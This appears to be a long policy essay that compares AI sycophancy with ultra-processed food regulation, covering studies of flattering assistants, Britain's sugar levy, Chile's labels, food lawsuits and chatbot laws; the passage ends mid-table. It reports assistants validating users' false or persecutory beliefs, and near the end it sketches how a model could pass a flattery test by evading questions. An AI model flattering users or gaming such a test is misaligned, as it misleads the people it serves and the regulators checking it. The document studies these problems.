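Evidence about what the assistant said bears more directly on whether users are harmed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. (Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, also led the 2023 study of what raters prefer.) Where the risk was moderate or severe, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as answering "CONFIRMED" to a user who believed people were persecuting him. Claude seldom invented such ideas itself.

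The researchers also described roughly 50 cases where users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false ideas that Claude had supported. Some users ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected. This is better evidence that flattery contributes to such beliefs, although the users often asked for validation and may have held the beliefs already.

The randomized trials can't settle the question because serious crises are too rare. At the rate OpenAI reported, a trial of 1,364 people would include about one person with signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. A company could learn more by releasing a less flattering model to a random half of its users a month early and comparing how often signs of crisis appear in each half. This wouldn't make anyone's assistant more flattering than before.

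### Whether users notice flattery

The user-choice view is strongest if people know they are getting flattery and want it anyway. People do seem to notice agreement. At the end of Ibrahim's trial, participants rated how much their AI had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the version they had been given.

It is harder for people to recognize that the agreement was undeserved. In Cheng's live chats, 7% of people who talked to the approving AI described it, without being asked, as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. Neither AI was objective, since the researchers had decided its verdict before the person told their story. In about 9% of the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, writers expressed serious concern about flattery, and in only about 1% did they say it had damaged their trust in ChatGPT, but those figures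 come from people who were already discussing the problem.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared how reliable an assistant was with how much people liked it. The study used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one given no extra instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the version with no extra instructions 60%, the mildly flattering version 45%, and the strongly flattering version 9%.

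They then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of these versions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that ordinary assistants already offer about as much validation as people like.

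The experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Users can't look up the answer to a question about the working week, so they had few chances to catch the strong flatterer in an error. People may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. The considerate rewrites of Reddit comments showed that manner and disagreement can be separated.

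Flattery also did no detectable harm in the most practical task that Naveed and Fain studied. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. But an email about noise is fairly easy to write, and a user with a weak business plan might need criticism more.

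### Whether they want it once they know

Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a short conversation with each of three unlabeled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. About 55% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

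This gives the user-choice view some support. People who chose the sycophantic AI mostly wanted to feel understood, and their preference didn't depend on being misled about the quality of its advice. But they chose after three messages with each AI, and nobody had told them that one of them would support almost anything they said.

I know of no trial in which people are told this and then choose. Ibrahim and colleagues list warnings about flattery as a topic for future research. Cheng's labels showed only whether a human or an AI had written the reply. Researchers could run a simple version of such a trial by repeating the choice among three AIs and telling half the participants which one had been instructed to agree with them. If about 55% of that half still chose that AI, it would be much harder to argue that users are being misled. If the share fell to 20%, most of those who chose it in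 the original study probably hadn't understood what they were choosing.

### Whether people change their minds later

People can also change their minds as they use an assistant for longer. In Kirk's trial, people at first found warm versions more engaging than cold ones, but the gap shrank as they came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any point in the month. First-day ratings of helpfulness would therefore mislead a company less than first-day ratings of how engaging an assistant is.

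Flattery seems to keep its appeal for longer. In Ibrahim's trial, people kept rating the flattering AI as more helpful than the neutral one over all 12 sessions, and felt increasingly understood by it. So far, there is little evidence that users tire of flattery within three weeks.

However, both teams asked people about the conversation they had just finished. Even in the third week, the ratings were immediate reactions, so they couldn't reflect how the advice turned out. The forward-looking self in Kleinberg's model might care more about that outcome than about how the conversation felt.

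Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of later regret. In about 50 instances, users sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had written or coached them on, and came back unhappy about it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Yet among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-up than average. These findings show that approval at the time is compatible with a bad result, but not that the same people changed their minds, because the regrets and the ratings came from different sets of conversations.

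Asking people again later wouldn't reveal every harm. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's support expressed no regret, because they still held the beliefs. They might say they were satisfied if surveyed a month later. Even their considered judgment is a poor guide to their welfare, since the assistant may have helped to distort it.

### How this compares with the evidence on diet

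Hall's first diet trial had only 20 participants, but its main result, about 500 extra calories a day, came from weighing food. Ibrahim's trial was almost 70 times as large, but it relied on self-reports and found much smaller effects. Its participants were also free to ask another assistant for advice between sessions, which could have made differences between the groups harder to detect.

The flattery experiments isolate a cause better than Hall's diet trial does. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same underlying model, tone and format for each version, and varied mainly how it responded to people's views. Hall's two diets differed in several ways at once, so his trial showed that people ate more on one of them, but not exactly why. Researchers don't know, however, whether flattery from assistants does much lasting damage.

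Trials of ultra-processed food and of flattering assistants have lasted only weeks. For flattery, a trial of even a few months would help if researchers measured something less dependent on the user's own opinion. They could ask a friend the user had quarreled with whether the user ever apologized and whether the two still talk.

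## What taxes, targets, labels and lawsuits achieved in food

Several governments have tried to change what people eat without waiting for trials that last years. Their measures can affect recipes, then what people buy, then what they eat and drink, and finally their health. A measure may succeed at an early step and fail at a later one. If a firm takes sugar out of a lemonade, the person who drinks it can make up the calories with a chocolate bar. The evidence also tends to get weaker at later steps, because a child's weight depends on many more things than a recipe does.

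### Two British attempts to cut sugar

In March 2016 the British government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, a tax that manufacturers and importers of sugary drinks would pay from April 2018. Also in 2016, it launched a voluntary program that asked the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake. The government's final report on the program, *Sugar reduction* (2022), gives the results for food sold in shops.

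| Food | Change in average sugar content, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | −14.9% |
| Yogurts | −13.5% |
| Sweet spreads and sauces | −10.1% |
| Ice cream, lollies and sorbets | −7.2% |
| Biscuits | −3.1% |
| Sweets | −2.8% |
| Puddings | −2.3% |
| Chocolate | −0.9% |
| All foods in the program | −3.5% |

These averages give more weight to products that sell well, so they can fall even if no firm changes a recipe. The drop for spreads came largely from people buying more peanut butter, which has less sugar than most other spreads. The average for food eaten out of the home fell by only 0.2% between 2017 and 2020. People also bought more of these foods, so the total sugar sold in them rose by 7.1%. Part of that rise came from people eating more at home in the first months of the pandemic.

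Drinks covered by the levy changed far more. Their average sugar content fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020. Sales rose by 21%, so the total sugar sold in them fell by about a third.

### Why the levy changed recipes

*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) explains that most taxes on sugary drinks aim to raise the price so that people buy less, while the British levy aimed to change what manufacturers did. Manufacturers were charged 24 pence a liter for drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, and 18 pence for those with 5 to 8 grams. Drinks with less than 5 grams were exempt, as were pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and drinks from very small producers.

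Suppose a firm sells 100 million liters a year of a drink with 10 grams of sugar per 100 ml. The table shows what it would owe with different recipes.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per year |
|---|---|
| 10 g | £24 million |
| 8 g | £24 million |
| 7.9 g | £18 million |
| 5 g | £18 million |
| 4.9 g | Nothing |
| 2 g | Nothing |

Cutting sugar by 20%, as the voluntary program asked food firms to do, would save this firm nothing, while going from 5 grams to 4.9 would save it £18 million a year. Firms therefore had a strong reason to get just below a threshold and no reason to go further. They also had two years between the announcement and the first payments to develop new recipes.

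Scarborough and his co-authors tracked the drinks on sale on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. By the end, the share with more than 5 grams of sugar was 34 percentage points lower than the earlier trend predicted. The same analysis found little sign of an effect on juices and milk drinks exempt from the levy, so a general shift away from sugar probably doesn't explain the change. Drinks in the top levy band cost about 7.5 pence a liter more than expected, which is less than a third of the levy on them.

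### Why drinks are easier to change than biscuits

Sugar in a soft drink mostly provides sweetness, so a manufacturer can replace it with a tiny amount of artificial sweetener and make up the volume with water. Many customers were already used to artificially sweetened drinks. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average household was buying more sugar-free soft drinks than drinks in the top levy band even before the government announced the levy.

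In a biscuit, sugar also provides bulk, crispness and color. A baker who takes 6 grams of sugar out of 100 grams of biscuits has to replace it with something else. Starch has about as many calories per gram as sugar, and fat has more than twice as many, so replacing the sugar with fat would add about 30 calories. By contrast, a 330 ml can of lemonade loses about 67 calories if its sugar falls from 10 grams per 100 ml to 4.9.

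The gap between 46% and 3.5% therefore exaggerates the difference between a tax and a request. Bottled and carton milk drinks make a fairer comparison, because they were exempt from the levy but had a voluntary target to cut sugar by 20% by 2021. Their average added sugar fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020, though many would still have stayed above 5 grams in Scarborough's data because milk itself contains nearly that much sugar. Their makers had a reason to cooperate, because the Treasury had said it would review the exemption in 2020. But the request did not work for all drinks. The sugar content of milkshakes sold in open cups by cafés and restaurants rose by 12.7%.

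### What the levy did to purchases, intake and weight

People were already getting less sugar from soft drinks before 2016, so the 46% fall doesn't show how much the levy achieved. To estimate its effect, researchers projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened. Nina Rogers, an epidemiologist at Cambridge, led three such studies. They are the study of purchases, *Estimated changes in free sugar consumption* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) and *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2023). "Free sugar" in the table means added sugar plus the sugar in honey, syrup and fruit juice.

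| Outcome | Difference from the earlier trend | Where there was no clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, March 2019 | 8 g (2.7%) less sugar from soft drinks per household per week, although people bought 2.6% more liquid | Confectionery and alcohol purchases did not rise |
| Intake, early 2019 | 4.8 g less free sugar a day for children and 10.9 g less for adults | The share of calories that came from free sugar |
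| Obesity, November 2019 | 1.6 percentage points lower among girls aged 10–11 | Boys aged 10–11, and boys and girls aged 4–5 |

The effect on purchases is surprisingly small. Sugar bought in the top levy band was 43% below the trend, but an increase in the untaxed band offset much of that fall, since a reformulated drink with 4.9 grams still contains sugar. The total also includes milk, which supplied about half of the sugar and hardly changed. The projection is based on sugar purchases continuing to fall at the old pace. If that decline would have slowed without the levy, the levy reduced purchases by more than the study's estimate.

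This study replaces a 2021 *BMJ* paper that the researchers retracted after finding they had weighted the data incorrectly. The original paper put the fall in sugar at about 10%, so older articles about the levy may give a figure almost four times too high.

The study of intake used food diaries from nearly 16,000 people and found much larger effects. Children got 3.0 grams less sugar a day from drinks and adults 5.2 grams less, while the purchase study implies a fall of only about half a gram per person. Part of the gap exists because the purchase study left out everything people drank away from home. But more than half of the adults' total reduction in sugar came from food, which the levy didn't tax. News about the levy may have made people more careful about sugar in general, or the voluntary program may have helped a little. The projected trend may also have been wrong. It is rather uncertain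 because only about 40 adults and 40 children filled in diaries each month.

Evidence on obesity comes from a program that weighs about a million English schoolchildren a year. The tax's estimated effect on older girls was largest in poorer areas, reaching 2.4 percentage points in the most deprived fifth. Obesity among these girls still rose slightly, from an average of 17.3% before the tax was announced to 17.9% afterwards, but the study estimates that it would have risen more without the tax.

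Obesity did not change overall among boys aged 10–11, even though boys drink more sugary drinks than girls and would be expected to benefit at least as much from the levy. In the least deprived areas, boys' obesity rate was 1.6 points higher than the trend predicted. Less sugar in drinks is unlikely to have caused that difference, so something else was probably changing children's weight at the same time, and it could have affected the estimate for girls too. The levy may well have reduced obesity among older girls, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it changed recipes.

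The government has since tightened the levy. In 2024 it decided to raise the rates to make up for inflation since 2018. In November 2025 it announced that, from January 2028, the lower threshold would fall from 5 grams to 4.5, and that sweetened milk drinks would lose their exemption. The new threshold deals with a weakness in the original design, because many manufacturers had stopped cutting sugar once they were just under 5 grams.

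### Swapping sugar for sweeteners

Because the levy taxed sugar rather than sweetness, a manufacturer could keep a drink close to the sweetness that tasters liked best and pay nothing, as long as most of the sweetness came from something else. This probably helped the levy succeed, because firms didn't have to sell drinks that people liked less, but it also meant the levy did little to wean anyone off very sweet drinks.

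Whether replacing sugar with sweeteners improves health depends partly on the sweeteners' long-term effects, which are still disputed. In short trials, people who make the swap tend to lose a little weight. Studies that follow people for years often link sweeteners to weight gain and diabetes, but people who are already gaining weight are more likely to choose diet drinks. The World Health Organization advised in 2023 against relying on sweeteners to control weight. For someone who would otherwise drink a liter of sugary cola a day, the sugar-free version still seems likely to be better. Mexico is more cautious about children and requires a warning on products that contain sweeteners.

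Substitution can also lead to arguments about what counts as sugar. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) affirmed that allulose, a natural sweetener, is a sugar. *The food health and ingredient claims driving lawsuits* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that customers then sued Liquid Death and the maker of David protein bars over "zero sugar" labels, and a judge allowed a similar case against the yogurt maker Chobani to continue.

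### Chile's warning labels

Chile went further than Britain. Since June 2016, packaged food and drink has had to carry a black octagon for each limit it exceeds on sugar, saturated fat, sodium or calories, with words such as "high in sugar". The same law bans schools from selling products that carry the label and restricts marketing them to children. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and again in 2019.

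As with the levy, a firm could avoid Chile's labelling and advertising rules by changing its recipe. *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. The share of products over at least one limit fell from 55% to 44% within six months, and a 2025 study by Rebolledo and colleagues found that recipes continued to improve after the stricter limits took effect. That study compared the products on sale at different times, so part of the improvement may have come from firms launching new products and dropping old ones.

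Under other parts of the law, children's exposure to marketing for labeled products fell by about 60%, and the availability of these products in public schools fell by nearly 80%. Taillie and colleagues estimated that households bought 16 fewer calories per person per day under the first limits and 36 fewer, less than a small cookie's worth, after the government tightened them. Purchases of sugar, sodium and saturated fat fell more consistently than total calories did, which suggests that people replaced some of the labeled food with other food.

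Paraje and colleagues' own study, published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, is the first to link the law to children's weight. It uses school records of 321,597 children who started pre-kindergarten, at about age four, between 2012 and 2015. The researchers compared children who started school in different years, because the law took effect for every child in the country at the same time and there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

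Children who started school in 2012 or 2013 had finished first grade before the law began. Those who started in 2014 spent about six months of first grade under it, and those who started in 2015 about 18 months. In Chile, the share of children who are overweight tends to rise over these years of school. If it rises by 3 percentage points in the earlier groups and by 2 in a later one, the law's estimated effect under this method is a reduction of 1 percentage point.

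After 18 months, girls were 2.85% less likely to be overweight or obese than they would have been without the law, and boys were 2.40% less likely. Since about 48% of the girls and 52% of the boys were overweight or obese at the start, these relative reductions would amount to about 14 fewer cases per 1,000 girls and 12 fewer per 1,000 boys. The average child's body mass index fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

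Attributing even this small change to the law assumes that the later groups would otherwise have gained weight like the earlier ones. The researchers could check this assumption only for children who started in 2014, using data from the year before the law. In that year, boys' weight changed at about the same rate as in the earlier groups, but girls' weight may have risen faster, so the estimates for girls are less reliable. Children who started in 2015 provided the largest estimates, but they were measured only once before the law, so the researchers could not check the assumption for them.

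The size of the effect also varied in ways that are hard to explain:

- Boys with 18 months under the law had benefited hardly more than those with six months (2.40% against 2.24%).
- The study found no significant effect in rural schools, or among children whose mothers hadn't finished high school.
- Girls in public schools showed no effect, although public schools had removed most of the labeled products.

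One explanation is that the law worked mainly through parents, and better-educated parents made more use of the labels or could more easily afford alternatives. Another is that better-off families were becoming more health-conscious anyway. Because Chile introduced everything at once, the study also can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the limits on marketing and school sales. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which supports such policies, paid for the study but had no part in designing or analyzing it.

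### Removing one ingredient

Governments have had clearer successes when they targeted a single ingredient that firms could replace. Artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, came mostly from partially hydrogenated oils. Manufacturers liked these oils because they were cheap and kept well, but other fats could replace them without customers noticing much. Denmark limited artificial trans fat to 2% of the fat in food in 2003, and in 2015 the FDA gave American firms three years to stop using the oils in most food. In 2017, Brandt and colleagues reported that hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen by about 6% more in New York counties that had restricted trans fat in restaurants for at least three years than in counties without restrictions.

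Britain's voluntary program to reduce salt in food worked, at least for a while. From 2003 the government pressed firms to use less salt, and it later published targets for dozens of kinds of food. Firms cut salt gradually, which gave customers' tastes time to adjust. Average intake, measured from urine samples, fell from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 in 2011. Progress slowed after 2011, when the government moved the program into a looser partnership with industry.

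Salt in bread is easier to cut than sugar in biscuits, because it makes up only about 1% of the loaf and bakers don't have to replace the lost bulk. But the slowdown after 2011 suggests that oversight mattered too, since bread had not become any harder to change.

### Suing the manufacturers

Taxes and labels apply to a whole industry, whether or not any company has done wrong. A plaintiff has to show that particular companies broke the law, and one who sues over an illness also has to show that the companies' products caused it.

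In December 2024, Bryce Martinez sued 11 food companies, including Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and Nestlé. He had learned at 16 that he had type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. According to Inside Class Actions' *Federal court dismisses ultra-processed food addiction lawsuit* (2026), he alleged that the companies had borrowed techniques from the tobacco industry to make their food addictive and aimed their marketing at children. His lawyers compared the case to the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, which ended in a settlement of more than $200 billion.

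Judge Mia Perez of the federal court in Philadelphia dismissed the complaint in August 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that she was concerned about how companies create and market ultra-processed food, but found too few facts to suggest that the food had caused Martinez's illnesses. He had not identified which products he ate.

Martinez's lawyers filed another complaint, three times as long. It ran to 437 pages and named 179 products that Martinez said he had consumed between 2009 and 2021 (Agneshwar and Wiesner, 2026, *UPF Litigation Update*). On June 30, 2026, Perez ruled that it still could not succeed.

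Her main reason was the "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Martinez had alleged that each product increased his risk. Perez answered that an increased risk does not show that any particular product, or company's products, made him ill. Type 2 diabetes has many possible causes, and the complaint gave no reason to think that he would have stayed healthy if he had avoided any one of the products or companies.

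This test is very hard to pass when many products contribute to the same illness. Suppose the 179 products together caused Martinez's diabetes, but any 150 of them would have been enough. Any of the 11 companies that made fewer than 30 of the products could then truthfully say that he would have become ill even without its food.

Courts have developed two exceptions for victims who can't prove who caused their harm, but Perez decided that neither applied. The first is alternative liability. If two hunters carelessly fire at the same moment and one pellet hits a bystander, a court may hold both responsible unless one can show that the pellet wasn't his. The second is market-share liability, under which makers of an identical product, such as a drug, each pay in proportion to their sales. Perez ruled that both require products that are equally harmful. The complaint described dozens of different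 ingredients in different foods and didn't suggest that all 179 products were equally harmful.

The judge wrote that the complaint might plausibly allege that ultra-processed food, or some of its ingredients, can raise the risk of certain diseases. She did not rule that such food is safe. The complaint failed because it didn't connect the general risk to what happened to Martinez. The feeding trials wouldn't have provided that connection either, since they measured what people ate over a few weeks, not whether a particular brand gave someone diabetes.

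Agneshwar and Wiesner, whose law firm defends companies in such cases, call this obstacle "likely insurmountable" for suits that combine many products and manufacturers. Martinez has appealed, so a higher court may decide whether they are right. In Florida, another plaintiff has narrowed his case to one disease and about 80 products. A case about a single product that someone ate every day would have a better chance, but few people eat that way.

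In December 2025 San Francisco sued ten manufacturers for deceptive marketing and for creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The food wars and the courts part II* (2026) explains that the city therefore doesn't have to prove that specific people ate specific products and became ill. The city wants the court to limit marketing to children and to make the companies pay for public education and better access to "real food". Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-processed food manufacturers face new litigation challenges in California and beyond* notes that governments used a similar strategy against makers of lead paint.

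The city still has to show that ultra-processed food harms people in general and that these companies are responsible for a public problem. The industry's trade group argues that companies that follow federal safety and labeling rules should not be liable for a nuisance. It also says that ultra-processed food has no agreed definition, DW reported. This objection has some force while the federal government is still working on one.

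So far, the two sides have mostly argued about which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court, and a judge sent it back to state court in April 2026. He reasoned that the city was acting for the state of California, according to Foley Mansfield's *Litigation Targeting Ultra-Processed Foods*. In August, a judge denied the city's request to recover what it had spent on that dispute, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*.

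None of these suits is known to have changed a recipe or anyone's diet. One could still matter if it gets far enough for a court to order the companies to hand over internal documents. Much of what researchers know about how tobacco firms developed food, including what Laura Schmidt found about Lunchables, comes from archives that exist because of earlier lawsuits against those firms.

### What the stronger measures had in common

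The British levy, Chile's labels and the limits on trans fat all depended on a number that a firm could control and an official could check, such as the amount of sugar in a lemonade. Nobody had to prove that the drink had harmed a particular person, or that the firm had meant to make people drink too much. The lawsuits have to address both harm and definitions, which is one reason they have moved slowly.

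These measures also applied to competing firms at the same time. A biscuit maker that cut its sugar under the voluntary program risked losing customers to a rival that didn't. Under the levy, however, a rival that kept its sugar had to pay for it. Similarly, a firm in Chile that kept its recipe had to put a black octagon on the product and could no longer sell it in schools.

A penalty works best when firms have an acceptable way to avoid it. Drinks makers could switch to sweeteners, and bakers could switch to other fats. If Britain had put the same kind of levy on biscuits, firms might have reformulated less and raised prices more. People might still have eaten less sugar, but they would have noticed the higher prices and probably resented them.

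Companies fought some of these rules anyway. Kellogg and PepsiCo went to court over Chile's restrictions on cartoon characters, arguing that the restrictions violated their trademarks. In 2022 Kellogg sued the British government over limits on where shops could display sugary cereals. It argued that the government should count the milk that people add, and lost. Companies can dispute precise thresholds, but the precision makes those disputes easier for a court to decide.

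The salt program and the milk drinks show that a government doesn't always need a law to get firms to change their products. In both cases officials set specific targets and published firms' progress, and makers of milk drinks also knew that a tax might follow. The sugar program published its results too, but biscuits and chocolate hardly changed. Publicity seems to help most when the change is easy or when firms expect something worse if they refuse.

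The effects on health were small or uncertain, except perhaps for trans fat. Even so, preventing obesity in just one child in a hundred matters across a whole country, and no single tax or label was ever likely to do much more. But these results give reason to doubt that changing recipes alone will solve the problem.

None of these measures stopped firms from optimizing food for taste. A drinks maker can still test five versions of a lemonade and sell the one that people like best, as long as all five contain less than 5 grams of sugar. That is a good outcome if sugar itself does the damage, but the levy leaves most of the problem in place if the damage comes from making food so appealing that people choose it over healthier food.

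## Which food measures could work on assistants

An AI company can change its product much faster than a drinks maker can. Manufacturers had two years to prepare for the British sugar levy, while OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for every user in about a day. But officials can't measure flattery as well as they can measure sugar, and this matters much more for some food policies than for others.

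### Promises to flatter less

The British government gave food firms a shared target for cutting sugar and published the results. AI companies have mostly set their own targets. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised better tests, proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Until then, its safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users.

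Some evidence suggests that such efforts work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 flattered less than half as often as GPT-4o. The evidence across the industry is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy over time, but that doesn't show that it fell.

OpenAI also wrote the test and reported the score, whereas the British government published the sugar figures itself. A score goes out of date quickly. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, and any of them could have undone earlier progress. A company that cuts only flattery takes the same risk as a biscuit maker that cuts only sugar.

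### A mode that puts long-term welfare first

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode trained for users' long-term welfare, much like selling a low-sugar version next to the original. Users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the coach disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it.

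The hard part is deciding what to reward. Suppose a user keeps asking whether a man who rarely answers her messages is interested in her. "He's probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, so a rater could reasonably approve of it every time. After six weeks of such answers, she may still be avoiding the obvious conclusion. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of reward, from cheapest to most expensive:

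- Developers could score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping her tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these features really lead to better outcomes.
- They could train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out, and use its predictions as the reward.
- They could ask users how things turned out and favor whole conversations that led to less regret. This is the most direct method, but the answers take weeks to arrive.

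One objection is that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrude on privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept this and want the surveys to be optional and to collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimize for signals such as return visits, and that this may also affect people's lives, but no one checks the effects.

Another objection is that a company could leave the training alone and instruct the model to act as a coach. One reply is that training a model to please will keep undermining such instructions. That may be too pessimistic, since a change to ChatGPT's instructions removed much of the flattery in April 2025.

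I think the proposal's main weakness is that it may not reach the people who need it. Turley expected most users to want the simple version of ChatGPT, and someone who picks a coach is probably already open to criticism. The mode would still be worth having, partly because it would show how many people want candor when a company makes it easy to choose.

### Labels, reminders and questions

Chile's black octagons give shoppers information about a product that they might not have. The first chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company must disclose that its companion chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person would think it was human. At least every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows are under 18 to take a break.

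*New York Senate Bill S3008C* requires a notice when a conversation with an AI companion begins and every three hours after that, for adults as well. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companies that don't comply, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Neither of these laws restricts flattery or efforts to keep users talking.

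Reminders that the user is talking to an AI probably do little about flattery. Most people who ask ChatGPT for advice already know it is an AI, and labeling replies as AI-written didn't weaken their influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A reminder may do more for a child who has begun to think of a companion chatbot as a person. Suggesting a break could also help someone who has spent an hour meaning to stop.

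A published sycophancy score would be a closer counterpart to the octagon, especially if companies improved their models to get a better one. A list of questions from Georgetown Law suggests what else companies should disclose. Two of its three authors are former senior officials of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Some questions are about testing, such as which benchmarks a company uses before release and whether longer memory makes flattery worse. Others are about money, such as whether the executives responsible for sycophancy are paid according to user growth or daily messages. An honest answer about pay would be particularly useful, because a company can't improve it by training a model to do well on a test.

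Georgetown can only ask companies for information, but the FTC can legally require it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test AI companions for harm. Such an inquiry can reveal facts that companies would rather keep private, but it doesn't require them to change anything. That December, dozens of state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter that warned about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for independent audits, but the letter doesn't require changes either.

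### Legal limits on flattery and engagement

An earlier version of Senate Bill 243 went further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed that version. Legislators removed these limits and a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025).

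A year later, several states passed limits like these for minors. Oregon and Washington acted in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both laws restrict manipulative engagement techniques, which SB 243 doesn't do (Morgan Lewis, 2026). In September, California's governor signed a second chatbot law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. New York's governor signed another in October. The table describes the limits in three of these state laws and in China's rules. Its Washington entry uses the wording of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier text than the one the governor signed.

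| Law | In force from | Whom it protects | Limits on flattery or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Users of human-like AI services, with extra rules for minors | Aimed at risks that include emotional dependency |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Known minors, and users of companions aimed at minors | Praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"; simulated guilt or loneliness when a user wants to leave |
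| New York's S. 9051-B | January 1, 2027 | Minors, and users whose age the company hasn't checked | "Flattery or sycophancy"; answers that put engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
| California's Adam's Law | July 1, 2027 (main duties) | Minors, and users whose age the company hasn't checked | Excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"; discouraging breaks; default limits on time, memory and notifications |

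Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's requirement to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Most California laws take effect in the January after they are signed, so there may be no such requirement until the replacement rules begin in July.

China's rules are the only ones in the table that already apply. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that the rules cover systems that imitate human personality in continuous emotional interaction, and forbid content likely to trigger extreme emotional responses in minors. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains that providers are liable if they don't comply. An essay in Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft rules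 might cover only companions or almost every chatbot, depending on how officials interpret "emotional interaction".

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only where it distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover an AI companion that talked a user out of getting medical help, but probably not ordinary flattery. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative and addictive design more broadly.

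The American limits protect minors, although the main experiments on flattery tested adults. Legislators may find it easier to restrict what companies do to children. Chile similarly banned labeled food from schools but left it on sale in shops.

### Four ways to define flattery

Suppose a 15-year-old shows an assistant her poem, and it calls the poem extraordinary. Under Adam's Law, whether this is allowed depends on how good the poem is. In Washington, it depends on whether the praise was designed to create attachment, and the evidence for that would be in the company's training records. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) doesn't define flattery, so it could make the praise illegal even if she deserves it.

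An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft of Adam's Law would have restricted "overly sycophantic responses". An analysis of a 2026 bill for the California Assembly defines an answer as sycophantic if it validates the user "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". This definition addresses the commercial motive directly. But a model that learned to flatter by imitating text, and whose flattery doesn't bring users back, could give the same bad advice without being sycophantic in this sense.

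### How a company could pass a flattery test

A regulator could treat flattery like sugar by setting a numerical limit on it. For example, a rule could test each assistant on 1,000 messages in which the user is wrong, and allow it to endorse the user's view in no more than 10% of its answers. A hypothetical assistant that does so in 18% would fail. The table shows its original results and three ways it could pass.

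| Version | Endorses the user | Avoids the question | Corrects the user | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 0 | 820 | No |
| Evasive | 90 | 90 | 820 | Yes |
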